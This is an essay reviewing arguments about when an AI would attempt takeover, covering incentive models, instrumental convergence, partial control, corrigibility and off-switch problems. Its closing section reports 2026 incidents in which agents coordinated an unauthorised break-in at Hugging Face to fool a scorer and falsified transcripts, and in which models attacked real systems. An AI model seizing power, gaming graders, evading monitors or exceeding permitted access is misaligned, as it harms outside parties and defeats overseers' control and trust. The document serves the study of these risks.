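Carlsmith argues that an AI that could take over easily might do so even if its values are not fragile, meaning that a future run by people would still be worth a lot to it. For example, an AI might get 99% of what it could possibly want from a peaceful future and still take over for the last 1%.

Even an AI with perfect values might take control, unless it objected to takeover itself, perhaps because it valued fairness or legitimate government. So when takeover is easy, value fragility affects how bad the world is afterwards much more than it affects whether the takeover happens.

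When takeover is hard, fragility matters much more because it can lower S. The AI may then dislike a future run by people as much as people would dislike one run by the AI. If S is 0.03, even a 5% chance of success would make an attempt worthwhile for the AI. Carlsmith suspects that something like this explains why many people who worry about AI expect a struggle over the future long before any AI is sure to win it.

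Fragility need not push S that low. People might never optimise the world hard enough for small differences in values to matter. The AI might also care about near-term things that a takeover would interrupt, such as finishing its work or following instructions. And people could raise S by offering AIs a share of the future, if they could make the offer credible.

Needing allies also makes takeover less attractive. Suppose the discontented AI can win only by joining nine other AIs with different values, and each AI would get a tenth of the world's resources. If its satisfaction rises in proportion to its resources, success is now worth 0.1 to it and peace is still worth 0.2, so it would refuse to join even if victory were certain. This calculation changes if the allies have similar values, or if a tenth of the resources satisfies most of the AI's wishes.

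### Whether most goals favour taking power

In the examples so far, every AI expects to gain something from taking over. The usual reason to think this would be true of almost any AI is instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for most goals. Several philosophers have examined how well this idea supports that conclusion.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often treat as one. The weakest is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that many agents will pursue it. The argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that many agents will pursue so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare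 and the rule of law matter too.

Showing that an AI is misaligned does not show that it would seek catastrophic power. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but would have little reason to conquer anyone. Thorstad argues that an AI would need a much larger flaw to want catastrophic power, such as giving far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. Thorstad doubts that the usual examples of failed training show flaws of that size, since many involve very simple systems.

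Thorstad told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence against the old fear that an AI would take such an instruction literally. It is much weaker evidence about what the AI would do with real power, because an AI can give a good answer without having good values.

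In the best-known attempt to prove the point mathematically, Alexander Turner and colleagues count the goals that favour each option. Suppose an AI can either shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or enter a room with three states and stay in whichever it likes best. Shuffling the rewards among the four states puts the highest one in the room three times out of four. In this sense, most goals favour staying switched on.

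Thorstad replies with a puzzle called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that the AI can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and the room still has three, the same method of counting implies that 97% of goals favour Dreamland. If that is right, developers have an easy way to make AIs safe. If it is wrong because a clever AI would see that Dreamland's states are much alike, then the number of states was a poor guide to the AI's behaviour. Thorstad adds that an AI acts on the goals it has, and counting shuffled goals reveals little about those.

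In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and finds that this assumption, even if granted, gives little support to the usual conclusion. In a one-off choice between any two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With more options or a series of choices, she leans towards options that leave less to chance, keep her desires from changing, or give her more choices later.

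None of these is a general bias towards survival or gathering resources. If Sia's presence would make the future less predictable, staying alive might leave more to chance. Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but not enough to justify the time and risk of trying to become one. In Carlsmith's terms, ambition is only one of the five factors.

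Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea. On Tarsney's simplest definition, one position gives an AI more power than another if it lets the AI do everything the other does, and more. An AI with random goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position when offered both. If that position expands what the AI can achieve in every direction, the AI is almost certain to choose it, and will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there.

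Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither option gives more power in this sense. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of options in a way that predicts what an AI with unknown goals will prefer. But Tarsney expects the idea to predict more about AIs that have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, because an agent that can do almost anything gives up very few of the possibilities it would otherwise have had.

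Tarsney's result fits Carlsmith's model well. The argument that almost any goal would lead an AI to seek power is strongest when the AI can gain near-total power at little risk, and Carlsmith's model predicts that even a contented AI will attempt a takeover in that case. When takeover is risky, we need to know something about the particular AI to predict whether it will try. Gallow and Tarsney both assume random goals, so neither result can establish what a trained AI will want.

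### Conflict without destruction

Even if AIs seek power and come into conflict with people, the conflict may not destroy humanity. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, gives several reasons to expect conflict: companies will want AI workers that promote their interests over those of other people, AIs will compete with humans for scarce resources, and people will try to keep control of AIs that may not want to be controlled.

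Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, replies that nation-states also plan far ahead, put some people's welfare above that of others, and often come into conflict, but nobody concludes from this alone that they will destroy humanity. Wanting power also doesn't mean wanting as much as possible. A father needs some power to look after his children, but more power is not always worth what he would have to give up for it. Svarc says that Cappelen and colleagues would have to show that, for a wide range of goals, an AI's best course is to pursue power even if that destroys humanity, and finds no defence of this claim in their paper.

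In response, Cappelen and colleagues sympathise with the general point and accept that the force of instrumental convergence is still under investigation. But they see two problems with the comparison with states. First, states keep the peace partly through deterrence, which requires roughly comparable power, and people may be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI. Second, Cappelen and colleagues are concerned with survival over thousands of years, and they think states themselves might well cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction in that time.

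They add that people could make a takeover attempt more likely by treating AIs badly. An AI has less to lose from a fight (a low S in the threshold model) if people constantly frustrate its goals and it expects them to destroy and replace it.

The reply about deterrence is convincing for a superintelligence that nobody can restrain, but much less so for AIs that could lose. A state considering an attack on a strong neighbour has to weigh the real chance of defeat and its consequences, which are two of Carlsmith's five factors. Svarc's comparison is therefore reasonable as long as AIs face similar risks, but much weaker once they don't.

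### What partial control does

Partial control means limiting what an AI can do so that a takeover is less likely to succeed, though still possible. Developers might restrict the AI's access to money, computers or weapons, monitor its actions, or keep a reliable way to shut it down. These measures aim to ensure that a takeover attempt could fail, and they do not require the AI to have better values.

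Lowering p makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and if p falls below S, the AI has no reason to try. Suppose control reduces the chance of success from 99.9% to 98%. The contented AI stops trying, so the risk from it falls from near certainty to nothing. The discontented AI still tries and almost always wins. If control reduces p to 50%, it still tries and wins half the time. It stops trying only when p is 20% or lower.

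Blocking some routes to power can also help if the AI is averse to the routes that remain. For example, if they all involve deception, an AI that strongly dislikes deceiving people may not try to take over, even though it could succeed.

Control therefore widens the alignment target. If an AI without inhibitions is certain to win, it stays peaceful only if peace is at least as good for it as victory. If control keeps its chance of success at 50%, it stays peaceful whenever it prefers peace to an even chance of victory or defeat (S above 0.5). That includes many AIs that would be terrible rulers. People can then survive alongside an AI that misunderstands much of what they value, provided it prefers peace to gambling on a takeover.

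These numbers simplify the real situation. The AI would act on its own estimate of p, and an AI that overrates its chances might try to take over, fail and still kill many people. Developers also cannot measure S directly, so they would not know how low p has to be to prevent an attempt. If they run many AIs with different values, one with an unusually low S might try to take over even though the others stay peaceful.

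If MIRI is right that people could not stop a superintelligence, p stays close to 1 and the model supports the pessimists. Carlsmith agrees that this situation would be extremely scary. Partial control is most promising for AIs that are capable enough to be useful and perhaps dangerous, but not so capable that precautions make no difference.

### How long control has to last

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that control can keep humanity safe for long. They consider "oversight", in which people reliably detect AIs that plan to destroy humanity and disable them in time. They argue that most safety measures depend on at least one step that can go wrong. A human supervisor may miss a warning, a shutdown switch may fail, and a programmer may make a mistake in the code that monitors the AI.

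Small annual risks add up over the few thousand years that Cappelen and colleagues want humanity to survive, although they say their challenges could apply to shorter periods too. If AI has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the years are independent, the chance of avoiding one for 1,000 years is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. Over 3,000 years it is about 5%. For a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years, the annual risk would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

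The risks in different years may not be independent, however. Uncertainty about one lasting fact, such as whether the safety methods work, does not add up over time as repeated new risks do. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the methods have a hidden flaw that has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a 90% chance that they work perfectly. The risk in the first year is again 0.1%, but the chance of surviving 1,000 years is about 90%, because people who have sound methods keep them.

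The calculation also assumes that the risk never falls. If it starts at 0.1% per year and halves every decade, the total risk over all future time is only about 2%. AIs might help lower the risk by improving the methods people use to monitor and restrain them.

Cappelen and colleagues accept that AIs could help, but expect progress to be uneven. They expect new abilities to sometimes appear before anyone has found a way to control them, and even a short gap could lead to great damage. Five years with a 10% risk each year carry slightly more total risk than five hundred years with a 0.1% risk each year.

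Cappelen and colleagues also doubt that people would stop at a safe level. If AIs are powerful and perfectly safe, researchers have every reason to make them more powerful, and giving up a little control might bring a large increase in power. They think developers already behave this way, building more capable AIs even though the ones they have are very unlikely to cause serious harm.

This is a serious objection to relying on control forever, but control may only need to last through a transition. Carlsmith hopes that early AIs, while still too weak to take over easily, can improve alignment research, control methods, computer security and perhaps human coordination. Control can be much less reliable if it is needed for a shorter period. With a risk of 0.1% per year, people have a 98% chance of getting through a twenty-year transition. At 5% per year, the chance is only 36%, about the same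 as for the 1,000 years at 0.1%. So control during a transition has to be good, though not nearly perfect, and new AIs may arrive especially fast in those years.

If AIs keep becoming more capable until nobody can restrain them, p approaches 1, and it is no longer enough for an AI to be fairly content with peace. By then, the transition would need to have produced either AIs whose motives rule out rogue actions however good the odds, or a lasting limit on how capable AIs become.

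## AI that follows instructions instead of sharing human values

An AI could turn down a takeover it would win without sharing human values. It could do what people ask and let them correct it or switch it off. People would then decide what future to aim for, and the AI's own ideas about a good future would matter much less. This may make the alignment target wider, but if the AI's obedience has to be very exact, obedience is a narrow target too.

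### Two ways to build a superintelligence

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky describes two approaches to alignment. Developers can aim for a sovereign AI, which wants exactly what humanity would want after ideal reflection, or a corrigible AI, which wants something else but still accepts correction and leaves people alive. He warns that the approaches fail for different reasons, and that people who switch between them can confuse themselves about how hard alignment is. He thinks human values are far too complicated to teach on a first attempt, which rules out the sovereign AI. Trying to build a corrigible AI looks less hopeless to him, but still lethal.

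Yudkowsky's reason is that accepting shutdown goes against almost everything else an AI learns, since a machine can't do its job once it is off. He compares the developers' task to training a system on sums until it understands addition, then insisting that 222 + 222 = 555. The system might learn to give that answer in training, but the exception would very probably fail on problems unlike those it was trained on.

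The comparison is weaker than it looks. A system that answers 555 has made an error that the rest of its knowledge contradicts. An AI that lets people switch it off has made no such error, because it can know exactly how to stop them and still not do it. Yudkowsky argues earlier in the essay that contact with the world corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its goals. If so, it won't correct an AI out of obedience either, and any pressure to resist has to come from the AI's other goals.

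*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reprints parts of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI would resist a change to its goals for the same reason that most people would refuse a pill that made them want to commit murder: they judge the change by the values they have now. MIRI adds that solving hard problems largely means finding ways around obstacles, and that an AI with a job to do would treat a developer's safeguard as another obstacle.

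### An off switch the AI leaves alone

MIRI's researchers tried to design an AI without this pressure, starting with the simplest case they could think of. In that case, the AI has one score for doing its work and another for shutting down cleanly, and pressing a button switches it from the first to the second.

Suppose an AI has one score for doing its work and another for shutting down when somebody presses a button. If it cares only about the work score until the button is pressed, it will keep people from pressing the button or delete the code that makes the button work. If it instead counts the work score when nobody ever presses the button and the shutdown score when somebody does, it has a reason to keep the code. But if it expects 10 points from working and 6 from shutting down, it will still try to keep people away from the button. Adding 4 points to the shutdown score makes it indifferent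 to whether the button is pressed, but only until its expected scores change.

| | Points for working | Points for shutdown | The AI's incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 10 | none |
| After a setback | 7 | 10 | get someone to press the button |
| After a stroke of luck | 13 | 10 | stop anyone from pressing it |

After a setback, the AI gains by frightening people into shutting it down. MIRI held workshops on this problem with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and nobody came up with a really good idea. MIRI admits that the workshops didn't exhaust the subject, since the world has put far less effort into it than into string theory.

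Some readers of *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* think MIRI overstates the failure. One commenter argues that an older proposal called utility indifference, with a known adjustment, solves the narrow problem of the button. Another points out that the original work considered only agents that maximise expected utility, meaning they score every outcome and choose the action with the highest average score. MIRI anticipated such objections, arguing that the complications of the real world won't make the problem any easier. That is a fair point about AIs like those in the model, but Carlsmith proposes a different kind of AI.

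### Rules about actions

Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that a future optimised very hard for slightly wrong values would be worthless, and he finds it plausible that current training produces AIs with strange, inhuman motives. It follows that nobody should use current methods to build a sovereign AI. But he argues that an AI needs exactly right values only if it pursues its own vision of the long-term future without limit, and an assistant doesn't need such a vision.

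An AI built to follow instructions might still acquire a long-term goal. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many desires will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always want a little more matter and energy. Carlsmith answers that inhibition and fear of failure may still outweigh such a desire. He takes more seriously the possibility that developers will give AIs long-term goals on purpose, because customers want results that take years, but he sees little commercial demand for an AI that optimises every galaxy for the rest of time. Plenty of valuable work, such as watching other AIs for suspicious behaviour, needs no long-term goal.

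Some AIs will still have to pursue distant results. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI whose owner tells it to make a lot of money and not to break the law. The instruction to make money gives the AI reasons to gather power and to prevent anyone from changing its orders, so safety depends on how it treats the instruction not to break the law.

Carlsmith wants the AI to treat the instruction not to break the law as a rule about its own actions. An AI that cared about outcomes might try to minimize crime overall, and so commit one crime to prevent five. An AI following the rule rejects any plan that breaks the law. Similarly, a person who is honest in this way won't lie today, even if that means they will tell five lies later.

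Carlsmith would like AIs to relate to all their instructions like this. Such an AI follows the instructions it has now, even if they lead to its shutdown. It does not try to maximise the amount of instruction-following over its lifetime, which would give it a reason to stay switched on. It may work tenaciously for years to make money, but only because its instructions call for it. Carlsmith compares it to a virtuous person who goes to great lengths to save children's lives because virtue requires it.

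### Why a near miss might be harmless

Carlsmith illustrates how such motives tolerate error by imagining two otherwise identical AIs, one motivated by honesty and the other by "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that produced the same behaviour throughout training but differs from honesty in certain cases. Suppose honesty is part of what keeps the first AI from seizing power. The second AI is dangerous only if the two concepts differ in a situation where it could seize power, and if doing so would count as schmonest. Similarly, two people can disagree about whether some far-fetched statement would be a lie and both be trustworthy in practice.

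An AI that searches every possible future for the highest-scoring one ends up wherever its values are most mistaken. Carlsmith thinks a rule about actions works more like a filter. He contrasts sorting pictures of cats with making the most catlike picture possible. A program with a slightly wrong concept of a cat can still sort the pictures well, even if the most catlike picture it could make would be unrecognisable. Likewise, honest people check that a plan is honest enough and then choose on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action available.

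Even an AI that looked for the most schmonest action would have no particular reason to conquer anyone first. Power takes time to become useful, and it helps an agent bring about results more than it helps the agent act a certain way now.

Carlsmith says he has seen arguments for the fragility of value, though not very developed ones. He says he has seen none for what he calls the fragility of corrigibility, the claim that if one set of motives keeps an AI safe, a slightly different set that looks identical in training will probably lead to a catastrophic grab for power. He is right that the fragility of value doesn't imply the fragility of corrigibility. But the lack of an argument that obedience is fragile doesn't show that it is robust. He presents his own view as a guess, based partly on how well AI assistants have followed instructions in unfamiliar situations, and their record in 2025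 and 2026 is mixed.

### Ways round the rule

Rules on an AI's behaviour don't make it safe if a terrible plan can satisfy them. For example, an AI that wants money and refuses to lie may find a way to take control without saying anything false. Writers on AI risk call this the problem of the nearest unblocked neighbour. If developers rule out one harmful plan, the AI moves to the most similar plan that the rule doesn't cover. Carlsmith concedes that even an AI with a flawless human sense of duty could do this if it had enough routes to power.

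How serious this is depends on how many routes there are and how the rules cover them. Suppose developers forbid each route separately, and each prohibition has a 99% chance of working. If failures are independent, the chance of blocking every route is about 90% for ten routes, 37% for a hundred, and less than one in 20,000 for a thousand. Now suppose a single rule, such as never taking power that people haven't granted, covers every route. If the AI has a 99% chance of having learned that rule properly, the chance of blocking every route is 99% however many there are.

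A long list of forbidden acts is therefore a poor defence against a very capable AI. Carlsmith hopes for something closer to the single rule, where developers might eventually be able to tell an AI to behave "corrigibly" and rely on it to understand the word, while other obedient AIs look for gaps in the instructions. Partial control would also help by leaving the AI fewer options.

The penalty for breaking the law must also be the right size. Suppose an illegal deal would earn the AI 500 points more than the best legal one. A penalty of 400 points won't stop it. A penalty of 10,000 will, but the AI will then also turn down an ordinary deal worth 50 points if it sees a 1% chance that the deal is illegal, because the expected penalty is 100. An absolute ban would make it even more cautious. Carlsmith therefore thinks the penalty has to be finite, which means that a big enough prize, such as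 control of the world, could outweigh it.

He says a rule might also fail if an AI learns what lying is in terms of one understanding of the world and later comes to think in quite different terms, as physicists did when they moved from Newtonian to quantum mechanics. Its old concept of lying might then no longer apply to anything it does.

### Training rewards results

Training can teach an AI to break the rule its developers want it to learn. Suppose graders score an AI by the money it makes, but give it zero if they catch it breaking the law. Working legally earns 100 and breaking the law earns 130. If the graders catch half of all violations, breaking the law scores 65 on average, so training discourages it. If they catch only a tenth, it scores 117 on average, so training encourages it. Training favors obeying the law only if the graders catch more than about 23% of violations.

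That becomes harder as AIs take on longer jobs that people struggle to check. Yudkowsky argues more generally in *AGI Ruin* that human raters make predictable mistakes, so a system that perfectly learns what they reward will learn to exploit those mistakes.

This objection doesn't refute Carlsmith's argument, because he deals with a later step. In his comparison with sorting pictures, he assumes that the graders' verdicts are accurate and that the AI isn't faking good behaviour, then asks whether obedience will carry over to new situations. But all three problems matter to whether obedience is an achievable target.

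### Whether a clever AI would outgrow its rules

Yudkowsky has long promoted a more abstract reason to doubt that a very capable AI would keep such rules. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples will pay a penny to swap cherries for bananas, another to swap the bananas for apples, and a third to get the cherries back. According to coherence arguments, which build on cases like this, an agent can avoid pointless losses only by acting as if it maximised a single consistent utility function. On this view, a superintelligence wouldn't accept pointless losses, so it would end up as a maximiser, which doesn't fit with following rules like "don't lie now, whatever happens later".

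Carlsmith replies that an AI with rules need not have circular preferences. It can rank its options consistently at any moment, even though the ranking changes over time. At noon it cares about not lying at noon, and at one o'clock it cares about not lying at one. He sees nothing in the theorems that forbids this, since time isn't part of them. He also doubts that the losses would matter much, since people who want to succeed usually gain more from going to the gym or learning to speak in public than from making their preferences more consistent.

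Commenters on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* argue about the same assumptions. Some say that the axioms behind the theorems describe people, companies and language models badly. A defender answers that game theory and microeconomics are built on these axioms, and that they are the best available theory of rational agents. One critic prefers a theory that accounts for the resources that thinking uses, and another replies that a theory with a poor record isn't reliable just because it's the best available.

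Carlsmith's answer rebuts the claim that a rational agent can't live by rules, but it is less reassuring about the AI that makes money. If all that AI cares about at noon is whether its action at noon is illegal, it has no objection to rewriting itself then so that it will break the law at one. The rewriting might be legal, and it would make the AI more money. The rule would have to cover changes the AI makes to itself and any new AIs it builds, which Carlsmith does include among the things that instructions should forbid. So the theorems matter less than the ordinary problem of an AI with a strong goal looking for gaps in the rules that constrain it. Carlsmith also considers this the better way to put the worry.

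### Situations nobody can test

Developers also have to rely on tests they run before an AI is able to take over. MIRI compares this to finding out whether your colleague Bob would make a good dictator by first letting him rule a small town. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and could still beat him up, so you learn little from his good behaviour about what he would do with an army. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, said in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

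Carlsmith thinks the step from safe to dangerous situations could be smaller than MIRI assumes. Developers could make an AI more intelligent only while it has no dangerous options, test it at length, and then give it more freedom without increasing its intelligence, so that only its situation would be new. He points out that although image classifiers make absurd mistakes on pictures designed to fool them, they still classify unfamiliar pictures reasonably well.

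This would remove one source of surprise, if developers were patient enough to do it. It wouldn't help with an AI that behaves well to pass the tests, something no image classifier does. Carlsmith says he is very worried about this kind of deception and doesn't claim his argument deals with it.

### Whether obedience corrects itself

In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano argued that an imperfectly obedient AI might be good enough if it helped people to improve it, so developers need not hit a narrow alignment target exactly. An AI that only roughly understands what its overseers want can still work out that they would like it to understand them better. It would therefore help them find its faults and try to build successors that serve them more faithfully. Christiano called this a "broad basin of attraction" because many different starting points lead to the same acceptable place, and small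 deviations are corrected along the way.

The AI would not need a subtle grasp of human values to start in the basin. It could easily predict that people who press its off button want it to turn off, and that they don't want it to lie to them.

Christiano's claim requires the AI to care about what its overseers want now, including their wish to be able to correct it. If it accepts correction only because it shares their long-term values and thinks correction serves those values, a slight difference in values could lead it to oppose them. He also acknowledged that an AI that learned to obey from examples might stop obeying in unfamiliar conditions.

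Jeremy Gillen disputes this last point in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. He imagines engineers who can test a new cargo ship only on a lake. They soon find and fix the leaks, but the lake has no storms, so they eventually stop learning anything from their tests even though the ship may still break up at sea. Suppose an AI has 100 faults, of which 90 show up in tests and ten appear only once it is much more capable. If each round of testing removes half of the remaining visible faults, fewer than three of those are left after five rounds. The AI would then look almost perfect but still have all ten of the other faults.

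An honest AI could help look for hidden faults, but Gillen thinks it would often be guessing too. People sometimes drop a lifelong habit as soon as they examine it and realise they never endorsed it, and they couldn't have warned anybody beforehand. When developers train a fault away, they often can't tell whether they have removed the cause or only taught the AI to pass the test.

One commenter asks why an AI couldn't notice such a change as it happens and report it. Another adds that people who lose their religion often do so in stages, with suspicions along the way. Gillen accepts that this can happen but expects many of the changes to be quick. The basin therefore exists for faults that somebody notices while the AI still wants help fixing them, but nobody knows what share of the dangerous faults are like that.

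### Christiano's warning in 2026

Nine years after he described the basin, Christiano opened his lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that by a takeover Christiano meant AI systems pursuing their own goals and running the world as humans do now. In his scenario, a president who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after the takeover.

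Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026). He put the three-year risk near 50% if AI companies fail to take proactive steps (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*, 2026).

In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano says the plan is still to build an AI that follows instructions, meaning a superintelligence that does what people ask in the way they mean it. He expects better grading to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks none of today's approaches is more likely than not to keep a superintelligence under human control, and the hope is that AIs will find the solution themselves while progress is speeding up.

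This warning doesn't contradict what he wrote in 2017. A basin helps only the systems that start inside it, and developers can miss even a broad target if they rush or use poor methods. The warning shows that someone can consider the target fairly wide and still think the danger is extreme.

### Obedience as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, thinks developers should make corrigibility an AI's only goal. In an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he blames the earlier failures on the other goals. If an AI has the goal of making paperclips as well as accepting correction, he says, the paperclip goal will always give it a reason to resist correction, and removing that goal removes the reason. Potham and Harms (2025) describe an AI whose only objective is to empower a particular human to guide and correct it. The AI would do useful work because that person asked it to, and it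 would report its own flaws.

The AI should be indifferent to shutdown, since an AI that wanted to be shut down would switch itself off at once or alarm people into switching it off. An instruction-following AI would also have no moral values of its own, so its treatment of everyone else would depend on the person in charge.

Unlike Carlsmith's AI, Harms's AI pursues an outcome in the world, namely keeping a person in control. It might decide that the person would be safest if nobody else had any power. Carlsmith briefly considers giving AIs a long-term wish to keep humans empowered and calls it a dicey game. As Gillen explains, Harms tries to limit the danger with a strict rule against manipulating the person in charge, which is again a rule about actions.

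Harms hopes that an almost corrigible AI would be good enough. He imagines one that is 99% corrigible and cares 1% about paperclips. It could escape and make paperclips, but that would be very bad by the standards of the other 99%. When Wiblin asks which motive would prevail, Harms says that you don't know and calls the project "extremely dangerous".

The answer depends on whether the stray desire has a limit. Suppose obedience makes up 99% of the AI's motivation and paperclips 1%, and each part can be satisfied from 0 to 1. Staying obedient is then worth at least 0.99 and escaping at most 0.01, so the AI stays. But suppose the AI gets 0.01 for every thousand paperclips, with no upper limit. Escaping is then worth more once it yields more than about 100,000 paperclips. A superintelligence could make vastly more than that, so getting 99% of its motivation right would give people almost no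 protection.

A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* objects that the hardest part is getting such a goal into an AI at all, because an AI with some other goal could behave the same way during training. Harms doesn't claim to have an answer. In the same discussion, he says he can't tell whether the forces pulling an almost corrigible AI towards full corrigibility are stronger than those pulling it away, and doesn't see why Yudkowsky and Soares are so sure. He would much prefer that nobody build a superintelligence. At the time of the interview, almost nobody had tested his proposal in experiments.

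### How wide the target is

Obedience is a wider target than perfect values, because people can survive many errors in an AI's values as long as they can overrule the AI. Whether the future is also good then depends on who gives the instructions.

The target is narrower in some respects than in others. In particular, the AI must be willing to accept correction in every situation where it could win by refusing. That seems much easier to achieve than perfect values for an AI of moderate ability, which has few routes to power and which people watch closely. But a superintelligence would have thousands of routes, so one gap in its obedience could be as deadly as a missing value, and the target would again be narrow.

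Carlsmith is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that AIs with strange motivations would reject power over humans, but he shares their alarm at the idea of relying on that. He wants to do so only with AIs of intermediate ability, and only until they have helped find a safer way to build the next ones.

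## How misaligned AI agents behaved in 2025 and 2026

AI agents with roughly the intermediate ability Carlsmith has in mind already exist. An agent is a language model that works through a long task by itself, running commands and using tools. In 2026, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of outside organisations during tests. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show how training can produce motives that developers never intended. Humans did not lose control of the world, but how reassuring that is depends on why the agents misbehaved and what stopped them.

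### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to attack a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. Roughly 30–40% of the programs could not be broken through the specified flaw, so many agents had an impossible task.

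Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident involving AI agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to message one another and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and gained access to private records and code. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

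Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, so they had no need to steal the answers. They had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded from it that an automated scorer would check the record of their work and fail any agent that got its flag by a disallowed method. OpenAI wasn't using that check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and hoped to find clues about it at Hugging Face.

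METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, which was the main motive for about 60. About 30 mainly wanted solutions or the records of other agents' attempts. An AI classified the agents, and METR had little time to check the results.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few had scruples. One agent refused to take part. Another asked the group whether it could email a real researcher to request some data, and the agent that had first found a way into Hugging Face vetoed the idea as social engineering. So the agents had inhibitions of the kind Carlsmith describes, but these rarely limited what they did. METR's search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human,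 but none of them alerted anyone.

The agents also helped one another, and some risked failing their own task to run an experiment that could benefit only the others. Needing allies should deter an AI when the allies want different things and have to divide the gains. These agents were mostly copies of one model and seldom bargained over anything, so they hardly faced this obstacle.

At least 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. The falsified entries METR found were small, obvious trials intended to fool the automated scorer, and the agents rarely reasoned about deceiving people. METR can't be sure that it found everything, because OpenAI limited the investigation mostly to one week's activity and METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the material. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning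 and collaboration* objects that this method would fail completely if the AIs were scheming together. METR acknowledges that it might not have noticed if the model had misled it.

### Anthropic's four incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

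In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library that most programmers use to install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped when it realised the accounts were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outsiders after it was unable to abandon its task.

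Anthropic disclosed three of these incidents in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It described them then as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. Anthropic now thinks the models discounted considerable evidence that it was real.

Two experiments on Mythos 5 led Anthropic to change its mind. In the first, researchers edited the record of the incident to make it clearer that the internet was real, then restarted the model partway through. The model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the second, they showed fresh copies of the model the same computer outputs one at a time, without the history of the task. These copies were much more likely to see signs of a real system, so the model could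 apparently interpret the evidence when it had no exercise to finish.

This is a different weakness from a slightly wrong concept of honesty or law. An AI with an excellent rule against attacking real companies may still attack one because it concludes too readily that the company isn't real. Carlsmith's proposal to use rules as filters on an AI's plans therefore works only if the AI is honest with itself about the facts and has roughly the right rules.

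Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no attempt to hide evidence, no cooperation between models and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. The one model that stopped on its own may have done so by chance, since it usually continued the attack when researchers reran it from similar points.

### How a narrow fault spreads

The agents at OpenAI and Anthropic misbehaved while pursuing their assigned tasks, but training can also produce faults that extend far beyond any one task. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security holes. The model then sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about other subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model's answers were misaligned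 20% of the time on eight questions Betley's team had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 they had fixed in advance.

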